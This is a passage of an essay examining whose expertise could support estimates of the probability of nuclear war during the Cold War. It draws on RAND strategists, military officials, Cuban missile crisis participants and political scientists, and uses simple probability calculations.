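Wohlstetter gave much attention to a procedure called fail-safe, which reduced the risk of accidental war without removing it. American bombers sent up on an uncertain warning were to turn back unless they received an order to continue. Under the opposite rule, they would continue unless recalled, and one broken radio could start a war. He warned that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, the cumulative probability of accidental war would approach certainty. If each of 500 bombers had one chance in ten thousand of missing the recall, the chance that at least one flew on would be about 5% per alarm and about 92% over fifty alarms.

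Schelling took up accidental war in his 1960 essay "Meteors, Mischief, and War". Novelists had been writing about it, and he thought the matter too important to leave to them. His central point was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor that set off an alarm could start a war only if someone mistook it for a missile and decided to fire. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling later acknowledged that Wohlstetter's paper had profoundly influenced him.

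It followed that deterrence also applied to accidental war. What a leader did after a false alarm would depend on what he expected to gain by striking and to lose by waiting. A simplified version of the reasoning runs like this. Let *q* be the chance, in the leader's mind, that an attack is really coming. Let *S* be the damage his country suffers if the enemy strikes first, and *F* the damage if he strikes first himself. Waiting costs him *qS* on average and striking costs him *F*, so striking looks better only when

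q > F / S

If striking first would reduce his country's deaths from 100 million to 20 million, a leader might fire when he thought an attack only slightly more than 20% likely. If the enemy's missiles were so well protected that striking first would reduce deaths only to 90 million, he would need to be more than 90% sure. The same false alarm would be much more dangerous in the first case. So Schelling's remedy included forces that could survive an attack, which reduce the pressure to act in a hurry, as well as better radar and safer bombs.

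He also concluded that if each side's fear of attack made the other more dangerous, enemies had a common interest in reassuring each other. Schelling (2005), in a 1960 essay that *Daedalus* reprinted, called for "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent.

This changed what an expert on accidental war had to know. A perfect record of radar failures would give the number of false alarms but not the value of *q* in a frightened leader's mind. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND who was married to Albert, supplied some evidence on that point in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. Zarate and Sokolski quote her finding that signals which looked unmistakable afterwards had been ambiguous in December 1941, when plenty of evidence supported the wrong interpretations. Her study examined a real decision carefully, but it concerned a country that failed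 to recognise an attack, whereas the danger with a false alarm is that a country will see an attack that is not happening.

### War games and scenarios

A scenario is an invented but detailed sequence of events that might lead to war or occur during one. In a crisis game, people play the governments and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. A control team runs the game and decides what the players learn.

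A participant interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, recalled that the control team typically put in "lots of mischief", including false information about what each side was doing. In one game the players had agreed beforehand what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. When the crisis came, they argued about which stage they had reached, using the same arguments they would otherwise have had about what to do next. A planner could learn from this that an agreed procedure might fail to settle a dispute. But nobody could estimate the frequency of war by counting how many games ended in war, because the control team chose how much mischief to put in.

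Other games were mostly calculation. In *Alternative Civil Defense Programs and Postures*, a Hudson Institute report for the government's Office of Civil Defense, Brown (1964) ran thirteen attacks through a RAND war game called S.A.F.E. and estimated the deaths under seven levels of civil defence. The attacks on population ranged from a few hundred megatons to more than 14,000. Brown described the likelihood of war only in words. He thought that the cheapest programme, at $200 million a year, might suit a world in which war seemed extremely unlikely, and that one costing $1 billion a year suited a world in which it was merely unlikely. Kent had already found that people interpreted such phrases very differently.

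### Which war Kahn's institute thought likely

Kahn's main contribution was to divide the question by what was being deterred. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) treated deterring a direct attack on the United States separately from deterring other extreme provocations and smaller acts of aggression. A threat could therefore deter one kind of act and fail to deter another. He also objected to the usual picture of nuclear war, in which both sides fire everything at once. Shuttleworth's *Closed System*, an unfriendly review of Kahn's *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, describes the case against this "spasm" war as the book's main concern.

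By 1965 Kahn and three colleagues were willing to rank possible nuclear attacks by likelihood. *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965) called a massive Soviet attack out of the blue "extremely unlikely". Smaller attacks, arising from a deep crisis or made for bargaining during a war, seemed to them "the least unlikely" form of nuclear attack, and they thought planners had neglected these.

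The United States was building at least a thousand Minuteman missiles in underground silos and more than 500 Polaris missiles for submarines. In most war games the Soviet player did not attack these forces, because he would have used up more missiles than he destroyed. Wohlstetter had called for this kind of protection in 1958.

The rest was an interpretation of Soviet character. Brown and colleagues listed thirteen traits, among them a preoccupation with the Second World War, distrust of junior officers and extreme caution when risks became large. They quoted Soviet sayings such as "Communism is too important to be thrown away in a fit of anger", but admitted that the sayings' predictive value was uncertain. They also pointed out that the Soviets had deployed many weapons for a war in Europe but shown an "almost startling neglect of the intercontinental offensive mission".

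That record is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's warning seven years earlier of a vast increase in the attack the Soviets could deliver with little notice. He could fairly reply that he had written about what they might do if the United States left itself exposed, and that it had since taken precautions. Still, two groups from the same tradition, using the same methods, described different opponents, which shows how much the answer depended on the analyst's view of the Soviet Union.

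William Brown, the lead author, reached a similar ranking on his own. In *A New Look at the Design of Low-Budget Civil Defense Systems*, Brown (1965) wrote that analysts generally thought war after a long crisis far more likely than a sudden strike. He recommended planning for a crisis that gave people time to leave the cities. He added that war gaming suggested large attacks on cities were not rational early in a nuclear war. But he called an action irrational only if the leader who took it expected to lose more than a third of his own population, so the finding depended partly on how much loss Brown thought a rational leader would accept.

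Brown also tried to define an "intense" crisis as one in which a fifth of New Yorkers fled the city for fear of nuclear bombing. By that definition, there had never been an intense crisis, even in 1962, so his "most likely" route to war began with an event that had not yet happened.

Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future* argues that inadvertent war would become more likely as more organisations held nuclear weapons, since their training and discipline would differ. But it also suggests that small wars and accidents would create pressure for reform. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody could tell from the argument alone which would be larger.

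### Ten per cent and one per cent

The strategists rarely gave a probability, and when they did, it was usually because they needed one for another calculation. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, published a paper on war damage insurance in May 1953. According to *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, a compilation signed ajj (2022), he put the chance of war at 10% a year.

Insurance requires a figure of this kind. The fair annual premium on a building is the chance of war in that year, multiplied by the chance that a war would destroy the building, multiplied by its value. Such premiums would reward owners for building away from likely targets. In a war, a $1 million factory might have a 50% chance of being destroyed in a big city and a 2% chance in a small town. If the annual probability of war is 10%, the premiums are $50,000 and $2,000, and the owner saves $48,000 a year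 by choosing the town. At 1%, the saving is only $4,800. The town is safer in both cases, but whether the added safety is worth the cost of moving depends on the probability of war.

The other figure, about 1% a year, was the consensus at RAND in the early 1960s. According to ajj, it appears in a 1972 study by Jack Greene of the Office of Civil Defense that used systems analysis to make the case for civil defence. Analysts use the probability of war in such studies to help decide how much protection is worth buying. Suppose a shelter programme costs $1 billion a year and would save 30 million lives in a war. If the annual probability of war is 1%, the programme saves an average of 300,000 lives a year, at about $3,300 each. If the probability is 0.1%, each life saved costs about $33,000.

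The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and some of the difference may reflect a real change in the risk. Hirshleifer's paper appeared during the Korean War, before the United States had missiles in silos and submarines, and compares the assumptions behind his figure to those for a year of heightened risk. But systems analysis could not have produced either number. Analysts used it to work out what followed if war had a certain probability, and they chose that probability by judgement. Agreement within RAND was little further evidence for an estimate, because people who read the same reports and ate lunch together were not making independent estimates.

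### Hedley Bull's defence

By the late 1960s the strategists had many critics, including Philip Green and Anatol Rapoport, who accused them of presenting political opinions as science. Hedley Bull replied to the critics in "Strategic Studies and Its Critics", published in *World Politics* in July 1968. Bull was an Australian scholar of international relations who had directed arms-control research for the British government. He admired the strategists with reservations. In a 1961 book he had joked that the perfectly rational "strategic man" of their theories turned out, on closer acquaintance, to be a very subtle university professor.

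Bull addressed the charges that the strategists ignored morality, assumed too much rationality, used bogus scientific methods and stood too close to governments. He thought critics exaggerated the role of techniques such as game theory. Schelling's best ideas did not depend on the mathematics, which mainly illustrated them. His main argument was that governments had nuclear weapons and would have to make choices about them whether or not anyone studied the subject, so it was better for them to have help from people who reasoned carefully and exposed their arguments to criticism.

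Bull's argument is a strong defence of having strategists, but a weaker one of their authority on the probability of war. Careful reasoning can show that a bomber base is vulnerable or that a plan contradicts itself. It improves a probability estimate only if strategists also have good information about how often crises happen and what leaders do in them. Bull also assumed that critics could find the errors in a strategist's work, and a public quarrel soon tested that assumption.

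### The dispute over missile defence

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system meant primarily to protect Minuteman silos. In 1965 Brown and colleagues had expected Minuteman to be nearly invulnerable for at least a few years. The Soviets had since been deploying a large missile, the SS-9, and American officials feared that it would soon carry several accurate warheads.

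Wohlstetter, by now a professor at the University of Chicago, supported Safeguard. Its opponents included Wiesner; George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons scientist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project and become a popular writer. Rathjens calculated that about a quarter of the thousand Minutemen, or about 250 missiles, would survive an attack by the force the Pentagon feared it might face in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter calculated that about 5% would survive, or about 50 missiles.

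The basic calculation is short. Let *r* be the chance that an attacking warhead works, and *k* the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at. If the attacker aims *n* warheads at a silo, its chance of survival is

(1 − rk)^n

The value of *k* depends on the warhead's power and accuracy and on the strength of the silo. Accuracy matters most, because halving the average miss does as much against a silo as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Analysts who disagreed slightly about these inputs could get very different answers.

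Wohlstetter accused Rathjens of overstating the strength of the silos and of ignoring the attacker's ability to replace missiles that failed. An example with round numbers shows why replacement mattered. Suppose the attacker has 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos, 80% of the warheads work, and each working warhead destroys its target. If the attacker fixes all the targets in advance, half the silos face two warheads and half face one, and about 12% survive. If he can see which missiles fail at launch and replace them, his 1,200 working warheads are enough to destroy every silo.

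That August, an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 vote. In November Wohlstetter complained to the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for the field that grew out of the wartime work, and asked it to examine how Safeguard's opponents had used analysis in the debate. The historian Michael Howard, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, recalled "a distinct whiff of burning in the air" when Wohlstetter pursued an intellectual adversary. Rathjens and Wiesner declined to take part in the inquiry, saying that the debate had depended on wider questions than the ones Wohlstetter had picked out.

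The society published its report in September 1971 as "Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research". Its committee largely sided with Wohlstetter on the vulnerability of Minuteman. It found errors and misleading statements in the opponents' work, and it set out standards for analysts who advise on public questions. It did not try to decide whether the country should build Safeguard.

Many people objected, including members of the society. The committee had worked from one side's complaint, without the cooperation of the main people it criticised. The biochemist Paul Doty, an experienced government adviser on arms control, argued in the journal *Minerva* in 1972 that it had concentrated on one narrow part of the debate. Pentagon officials had also made doubtful claims for Safeguard, which the committee did not examine as carefully. Some members thought that a professional society should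 not judge testimony in a political dispute.

These objections cast doubt on the fairness of the inquiry more than on its arithmetic. If Rathjens had used the wrong figure for the strength of a silo, that was a mistake no matter who pointed it out. Competent analysts could check the figure, repeat the calculation and say which result followed from the stated assumptions. To that extent the strategists' claim to expertise based on method held up, and few other contributions to the debate about nuclear war could have been checked this way.

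But the opponents had a good reply on the larger issue. Even if only 50 Minutemen survived, the Soviets would still face American submarines and bombers. Safeguard's radars were vulnerable, and the Soviets could counter the system with more warheads, as Wiesner and York had argued about new defences in 1964. Wohlstetter thought it imprudent to let one part of the deterrent become an easy target, since the others might develop weaknesses too.

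Judging whether Safeguard would make war more or less likely required knowing how a Soviet leader's willingness to attack changed as the number of surviving Minutemen fell from 250 to 50, and how Moscow would respond to the defence over the following years. The society's members had no special knowledge of either. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting themselves to very small missile defences, and the United States closed its only Safeguard site in 1976, months after it became fully operational.

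## Military planners and officials: the case from access and experience

The dispute over Safeguard was ultimately about how Soviet leaders would behave, which no one could settle by calculation. Military officers and government officials could claim some first-hand knowledge of this. The officers ran the forces that would fight a nuclear war, and a few officials had sat with a president while he decided how much risk of war to accept. Both groups also read secret reports that most physicists and professors never saw.

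### What the officers knew

Time's *ARMED FORCES*, a late-1950s portrait of the Air Force under its chief of staff, General Thomas White, reported that a third of SAC's roughly 2,000 nuclear bombers stood on their ramps day and night, fuelled and armed. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, wanted them ready to take off within fifteen minutes of an alarm. Officers at these bases knew how crews checked an order, how often alarms sounded and how people responded, all of which affected the chance of an accident or a mistaken launch.

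They also knew how far practice fell short of the plan. SAC did not reach its goal of keeping a third of the force on this kind of alert until 1960, so a careful reader of the magazine would have been misled. In 1958 Wohlstetter corrected the belief that a third of the bombers were always flying, which may have been a garbled version of the same figure.

Officers drew up the war plans too. In *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons*, Wilson (2013) argues that officers thought about nuclear war more realistically than civilians because they reasoned from experience. His main example is Fleetwood, an American plan of 1948 that called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on about seventy Soviet cities. This would cause several million casualties and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. The planners did not expect the bombing to win the war. They thought the Soviet army would then invade Western Europe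 and a long conventional war would follow.

Experience was a less reliable guide than this suggests. On 8 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Army intelligence reported that the atomic bomb would have no decisive effect within thirty days. Japan offered to surrender two days later. Wilson thinks the report was right about the bomb, because he attributes the surrender to the Soviet attack on Japan. Historians still dispute this, and even if he is right, the senior people in Washington did not foresee the surrender.

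Ten years later Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, said that if the first nuclear blows settled nothing, "tough people would carry on across the radioactive ashes and water". That was reasonable to expect after an attack with the bombs of 1948, but much harder to believe by 1955, after both sides had tested thermonuclear weapons. These judgements were about how a war would go, and bore only indirectly on whether one would start.

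### White and Enthoven

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, brought economists and mathematicians from RAND into the Pentagon. Time reported in the early 1960s that such civilians often had more say over military planning than the generals did.

White, who had retired in 1961, attacked them in a May 1963 *Saturday Evening Post* article called "Strategy and the Defense Intellectuals". *The Other Legacy of Robert McNamara* (Rej, 2016) quotes his complaint about "over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors, mathematicians, and other theorists". White doubted that they had the worldliness or the motivation to stand up to the Soviet Union.

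This complaint was partly about character, but if worldliness meant a sense of how an armed opponent behaves, it was also relevant to the probability of war. A general who had served in the Pacific might well have more of that sense than a young mathematician. But nobody else could tell whether a general had it about the Soviet leaders or only believed that he did.

The best-known answer to the generals came from Alain Enthoven, a 32-year-old economist from RAND who ran systems analysis at the Pentagon. According to a much-repeated anecdote, which may have changed in retelling, he told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. His public remarks were milder. Time's *Defense*, a 1963 profile, quotes him telling the Naval War College that there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age" to cold analysis.

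The retort was correct about combat, since no officer had fought an enemy that also had nuclear weapons. But it did not address what officers had learned from running alerts and exercises. Enthoven also had no more experience of nuclear war than the general, so the retort gave no reason to prefer his judgement.

Enthoven made a better argument in a 1980s interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. He said that people in every profession, including his own, prefer the means they were trained to use. Officers who had spent their careers on bombers wanted a new and very expensive one, the B-70. They argued that it would be a safeguard against accidental war because a bomber, unlike a missile, could take off on warning and turn back if the alarm was false. Enthoven replied that the B-70 would *have* to take off on warning, because it could not survive an attack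 on its base.

Access to secret reports did not always help either. Enthoven recalled in an interview with WGBH that his analysts had the same clearances as the officers and found that official comparisons had greatly exaggerated Soviet strength. The comparisons credited the Soviet army, which had about two million soldiers, with 175 divisions. The American army had about one million soldiers and 16 divisions. That is about 11,000 soldiers per Soviet division and 62,000 per American one, so counting divisions made the Soviet army look eleven times as large as the American one when it was twice as large. When the analysts counted soldiers, they found that the two alliances had about the same number in central Europe.

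NATO justified its battlefield nuclear weapons on the belief that Soviet numbers would overwhelm its armies, so such an error in a classified table could make early nuclear use seem necessary. Enthoven was describing his own office's success about twenty years later, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

Officers also had their services' interests to defend. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer and skilled nuclear analyst, gives an example in *Thinking About America's Defense*. In 1959 the Air Force wanted SAC to take control of the Navy's new Polaris submarines, and the matter went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. A superior told Kent to set aside his normal duties and concentrate on winning the argument for the Air Force.

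The political scientist Samuel Huntington offered an explanation for the officers' frustration in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), published the same year as White's article. He argued that new technology had made the management of violence more difficult, and that the shift to deterrence required large permanent forces with professional officers to command them. Officers therefore needed more expertise than before, yet they were losing political influence.

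In his 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington treated the management of violence as the officer's special skill and left the political decision to use force to others. If he was right, officers could speak with authority about whether a bomber crew would obey a recall order, but not about whether Moscow would provoke a crisis over Berlin. Estimating the probability of war required judging both.

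### The planners' numbers

Some planners did give figures. ajj takes two sets of 1970 estimates from Greene's 1972 study for the Office of Civil Defense, and a later one from a 1983 guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had taken over civil defence. The last column of the table shows the cumulative probability over twenty years if the annual figure stayed the same.

| Estimate | Annual probability | Over 20 years |
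|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, 1970, median | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Joint Chiefs, 1970, mean | 1% | 18.2% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970, median | 1% | 18.2% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970, mean | 2% | 33.2% |
| FEMA, 1983 | 0.1% or less | 2.0% or less |

In both 1970 groups the mean is twice the median, which suggests that a few people gave much higher answers than the rest. For example, if nine people say 0.5% and the tenth says 5.5%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 1%. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that nine of the ten had answered half that.

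The Joint Chiefs' estimates are labelled PONAST II, the name of a study of how the country would fare after a nuclear attack. Such a study has to assume that a war has happened, so its main results would not have depended on how likely one was. Greene had a more direct use for a probability, in arguing for civil defence. ajj does not record how many people in either group answered, what posts they held or how anyone defined the war whose probability they were estimating. The "Joint Chiefs" figure might therefore represent the chiefs themselves or the analysts on their staff, whose experience would have been very different from the chiefs'.

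Each office also had a reason to favor a higher or lower estimate. The Office of Civil Defense could justify its budget more easily if war seemed likely, while the Joint Chiefs were responsible for the forces that were supposed to prevent it. The estimates differ in the direction one would expect from these interests, but only by a factor of two, which honest disagreement could easily produce. The Joint Chiefs' mean matches the 1% consensus at RAND a few years earlier, but the Pentagon was full of RAND reports and former RAND analysts by then, so the match is weak evidence that either figure was right.

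FEMA's figure seems to be of a different kind, because the agency had probably put nuclear attack in the lowest category of a rating scale without trying to work out a number. ajj obtained the figure by combining the guide's pages on nuclear attack with a definition more than twenty pages earlier. The guide came out in 1983, the year of Able Archer, a NATO exercise that former defense secretary Robert Gates has called potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War. The table doesn't show that the planners thought the risk had fallen by four-fifths since 1970.

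As far as I know, none of these estimates was secret. The planners may have used secret information to reach them, but outsiders couldn't tell from the published numbers what that information was or how much difference it had made.

### The odds over Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on a group of advisers called the ExComm, who saw the same intelligence and argued about the same choices for almost two weeks. If access and experience were enough to judge the probability of nuclear war, their estimates should have been similar.

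Officials who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis disagreed about how likely nuclear war had been. Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war were between one in three and even. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy put the risk of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred, though he thought even a very small risk of it was much too large. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) collects other recollections. C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McNamara had feared that he might not live to see another Saturday night. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1982 that he had never heard a colleague on the ExComm express fear of nuclear escalation.

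Part of the gap between Kennedy and Bundy comes from the different events they had in mind, since Kennedy spoke of war and Bundy of nuclear war. Both could be right if a war over Cuba had only a small chance of becoming nuclear. That chance is Bundy's figure divided by Kennedy's:

0.01 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 3%, or 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 2%

This seems far too low for a war between the superpowers in 1962. Scouras thinks that even a conventional war started by the Soviets would clearly have been likely to escalate to nuclear weapons. The two men must have disagreed about how great the danger was, not only about what to call it.

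Kennedy and Bundy also judged the risk at different times. Kennedy was describing how the crisis had felt before he knew the outcome, and he died a year later without publishing a considered estimate. Bundy had twenty-six years to think about it, but knowing that a crisis ended peacefully can make that outcome look more certain than it was. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play the risk down and sometimes to exaggerate it. Dillon and Taylor, who remembered little danger, had been among those readier to use force, while Kennedy and McNamara, who remembered a great deal, had leaned towards a settlement. With so few people, this pattern may be chance, but we would also expect it if their views on policy had affected their estimates, or their estimates had affected their views.

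The precision of the numbers is also doubtful. Scouras noticed that subjective estimates of nuclear risk tend to settle at either 1% or 50%, and took this as a sign that intuition on the subject is coarse. Someone who says "one in a hundred" may mean only that nuclear war is unlikely but worth worrying about.

Even so, later analysts have used these recollections to estimate the risk of the whole Cold War. ajj takes Kennedy's lower figure, 33%, as the least that the cumulative probability over the 38 years from 1953 to 1991 could have been, and spreads it evenly over them:

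annual rate = −ln(1 − 0.33) / 38 ≈ 1.05%

The result is close to the estimates from RAND and the Joint Chiefs, but the agreement depends on whose recollection the formula uses. Kennedy's higher figure gives about 1.8% a year, while Bundy's gives about 0.026%, or one-fortieth of ajj's result.

### The submarine

Nobody on the ExComm knew about what may have been the most dangerous incident of the crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba by dropping small depth charges meant as signals. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his nuclear torpedo made ready. Scouras writes that Soviet procedure required three senior officers on board to agree, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow.

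The account rests largely on the memory of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, and other Soviet submariners have questioned it. Savitsky may have given a serious order or briefly lost his temper in a hot, stuffy submarine.

Kennedy had worried about a clash with a submarine. In *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert's memoir of the crisis, the president asks on 24 October whether there is any way to avoid having the first exchange with a Russian submarine. McNamara tells him there is no alternative, because the danger to American ships is too great. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals that the destroyers would use, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. Kennedy and his advisers had foreseen such an encounter and tried to make it safer, but they did not know about the torpedo or that their precaution had failed.

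How much this should change an estimate depends on two further guesses, how likely Savitsky was to fire and how likely nuclear war was to follow if he did. If the chances were 20% and 50%, the submarine alone contributed a 10% chance of nuclear war, ten times Bundy's upper figure for the entire crisis. If they were 2% and 25%, it contributed 0.5%, which fits within his estimate. Scouras says someone could use the submarine and the other incidents to argue for either Kennedy's estimate or Bundy's.

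Hellman thinks the submarine incident alone justifies his estimate that a crisis like the one in 1962 has more than a 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. He adds that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten such crises. At exactly 10% each, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35%. Hellman, an engineer, took no part in the decisions of 1962, but he has read the Soviet accounts that came out decades later, and on this part of the question he eventually knew more than the president had at the time.

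Officials' access also left gaps in what they knew about their own side. Among the dangers of the crisis, Hellman lists Kennedy's forgetting that the United States had put missiles in Turkey similar to those he was demanding Khrushchev remove from Cuba. President Dwight Eisenhower had predicted in 1959 that the Soviets would react badly to missiles in Turkey, but by 1962 nobody was paying attention to his warning. The advisers also did not know that Fidel Castro, who expected an invasion, was urging Khrushchev to use the missiles first.

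These officials did learn at first hand how American leaders behaved when they thought war was close, including which arguments carried weight, how opinions shifted and how reluctant the president was to order an attack. This was good evidence of the American government's willingness to start a war deliberately. They learned much less about Khrushchev, and almost nothing about what a captain who could not reach his headquarters might do.

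### "To Cap the Volcano"

Bundy relied heavily on this kind of knowledge in "To Cap the Volcano", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1969. He had left the White House three years earlier, after serving both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. The superpowers were about to begin talks on limiting their missiles, and he wanted them to stop the arms race.

Bundy argued that analysts had misjudged how political leaders think about nuclear weapons. In their calculations of advantage, analysts could count tens of millions of deaths as "acceptable" damage. Bundy said that no real leader in Washington or Moscow thought like this. He said that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city of the leader's own country would be "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history.

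If Bundy was right, much of the strategists' work had little bearing on the probability of deliberate war. He thought an action was irrational if it led to the loss of a single city, whereas William Brown had set the threshold at more than a third of the population. The Safeguard dispute, which was at its height when Bundy wrote, would also have mattered much less than the participants believed, because even a handful of surviving Minuteman missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet leader.

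A former national security adviser was unusually well placed to make this claim about American presidents, but less so about Soviet leaders, whom he had never watched reach a decision. Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba supports the claim, but it is one case. Wohlstetter had drawn the opposite lesson from the Soviet Union's recovery after the Second World War. He could also object that a government that plans its defences around an enemy's good sense will be in trouble if a less sensible leader takes over.

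Kennedy's conduct creates a different problem for Bundy. The president dreaded nuclear war as much as anyone, yet he blockaded Cuba during a crisis in which, by his own account, the odds of war seemed at least one in three. Perhaps he did not mean the figure literally. If he did, a leader can regard the loss of one city as a catastrophe and still take a large risk of losing many, because every alternative also looks dangerous. Bundy's argument gives good reason to think that neither government would have deliberately started a nuclear war. It is much less reassuring about inadvertent war, in which the first nuclear weapon might be fired by someone like Savitsky, who was not a political leader and may have thought that the war had already begun.

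## Political scientists and psychologists: the case from the study of war

Political scientists and psychologists could compare many governments across centuries of crises and wars, while Bundy had watched one government closely through a few crises. Their case followed from Schelling's point that decisions cause war. If a nuclear war would begin with a government's order, it would be a political act like earlier wars, and the people who study such decisions should be the best judges of its likelihood. This argument is strongest for deliberate war. It also applies to inadvertent war where leaders misread each other, but political scientists have no special knowledge of whether a warhead will explode in a plane crash.

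### Counting past wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, drove an ambulance in the First World War and later collected statistics on what he called deadly quarrels. In a 1944 paper he took a list of wars compiled by the American scholar Quincy Wright and counted how many began in each year from 1500 to 1931. He counted 299 wars in 432 years, an average of 0.69 a year. Richardson compared the yearly counts with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that events follow when they occur independently at a constant average rate.

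| Wars beginning in a year | Years observed | Years expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216 |
| 1 | 142 | 150 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 2 |

The fit is close, which suggests that the chance of a war starting in a given year did not depend on how long peace had lasted, as a constant annual probability assumes. But the list mixed small wars with large ones, and the largest may not have started at a steady rate even if wars overall did.

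J. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, began the Correlates of War project in 1963 to collect such data under consistent rules. He and the historian Melvin Small counted a conflict between states as a war only if at least 1,000 combatants died in battle. Their book *The Wages of War* (1972) listed fifty wars between states from 1816 to 1965, and other scholars could test their ideas against this list.

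Anyone estimating the probability of a superpower war from such a list has to decide which wars are comparable. If only the two world wars count, the rate over the 130 years from 1816 to 1945 is 1.5% a year, which implies a 46% chance of at least one such war in forty years. Adding the Crimean War and four other wars with great powers on both sides raises the rate to 5.4% a year and the forty-year chance to 89%.

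There are good reasons to doubt that either figure applied to the Cold War. Six great powers form fifteen pairs that might fight, while the Cold War centred on one pair. No government before 1945 expected to lose its cities within hours of starting a war. The figures are also rates of war in general, and a war need not become nuclear. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea for almost three years, and the United States did not use its nuclear weapons. Singer and Small had also found that close alliances were associated with more war in the twentieth century but less in the nineteenth. If that pattern could reverse without nuclear weapons, it might change again with them. But excluding the wars before 1945 left researchers with almost no wars to count.

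### Waltz and the price of a mistake

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations at Berkeley, thought that nuclear weapons had changed the decision to go to war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that governments had often started wars because they hoped to win with bearable losses. In his view, leaders could easily hold such hopes when victory depended on a complicated comparison of armies, but they could see without careful calculation that losing several cities would outweigh almost any gain. By 1990, Waltz was writing that the probability of major war between nuclear states approached zero.

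A simple model shows the force of this argument. The political scientists Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, described an attacker who weighs what war would bring against what he could gain without one. Let *p* be the chance, in the attacker's mind, that the defender will fight. Let *W* be the value to him of a war, *G* the value of a gain that nobody resists, and *N* the value of leaving things alone. He attacks if

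pW + (1 − p)G > N

Suppose a potential attacker values leaving things alone at 0, an unresisted gain at 10, and a war at −40. Attacking looks worthwhile to him if he thinks the chance of resistance is below 20%. If the war would be nuclear and he values it at −1,000, the chance must be below 1%. A nuclear threat can therefore deter him even if he thinks the defender is probably bluffing.

The historical evidence was less clear. Across 54 crises from 1900 to 1980, Huth and Russett found no systematic link between a defender's possession of nuclear weapons and its success in deterring attacks on other countries. They cited a study in which A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that nuclear powers prevailed in only about half of the deterrence crises they examined. They also cited Erich Weede, who had found that mutual nuclear deterrence prevented war both between the superpowers and between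 their allies on opposite sides. These findings were compatible with Waltz's claim, which concerned two states that both had nuclear weapons. But there were few such pairs, and one of them, the Soviet Union and China, had already fought in small but deadly clashes on the Ussuri River in 1969.

Political scientists also had more than one explanation for the superpowers' caution. In *Deterrence and Cold War*, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein discuss the political scientist John Mueller's argument that memories of the Second World War restrained the superpowers, which knew that even a conventional war would be terrible. Waltz thought that a world with two dominant powers was more stable than one with several. All three explanations predicted peace between the superpowers in the 1980s, but gave different reasons to expect it to last.

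### Leaders who misread each other

In Huth and Russett's model, *p* and the three values exist only in a leader's mind. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, drew on psychological experiments and diplomatic history to examine how leaders form such beliefs. People tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and they often assume that an opponent sees them as they see themselves. A government that regards its own missiles as obviously defensive may take the other side's alarm as proof of hostility. A show of firmness could therefore restrain an enemy looking for an easy gain but frighten one that already felt threatened.

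In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis agreed with Waltz that leaders who could not protect their countries from retaliation had strong reasons to be careful. He was less sure that they would always understand their situation.

Lebow was more pessimistic. His book *Between Peace and War* (1981) examined crises of brinkmanship, in which a government challenges a rival's commitment because it expects the rival to back down. He found that governments usually had little evidence for that expectation. Their leaders faced trouble at home or abroad, felt they had to act, and persuaded themselves that the challenge would work. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance, in which a person who sees only bad choices settles on one and stops noticing the signs that it will fail.

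Stein found the same pattern in Egypt's decision to fight a war of attrition against Israel in 1969. Egyptian leaders expected to inflict heavy casualties along the Suez Canal and expected Israel to limit its losses by not widening the war. Israel responded by bombing deep inside Egypt.

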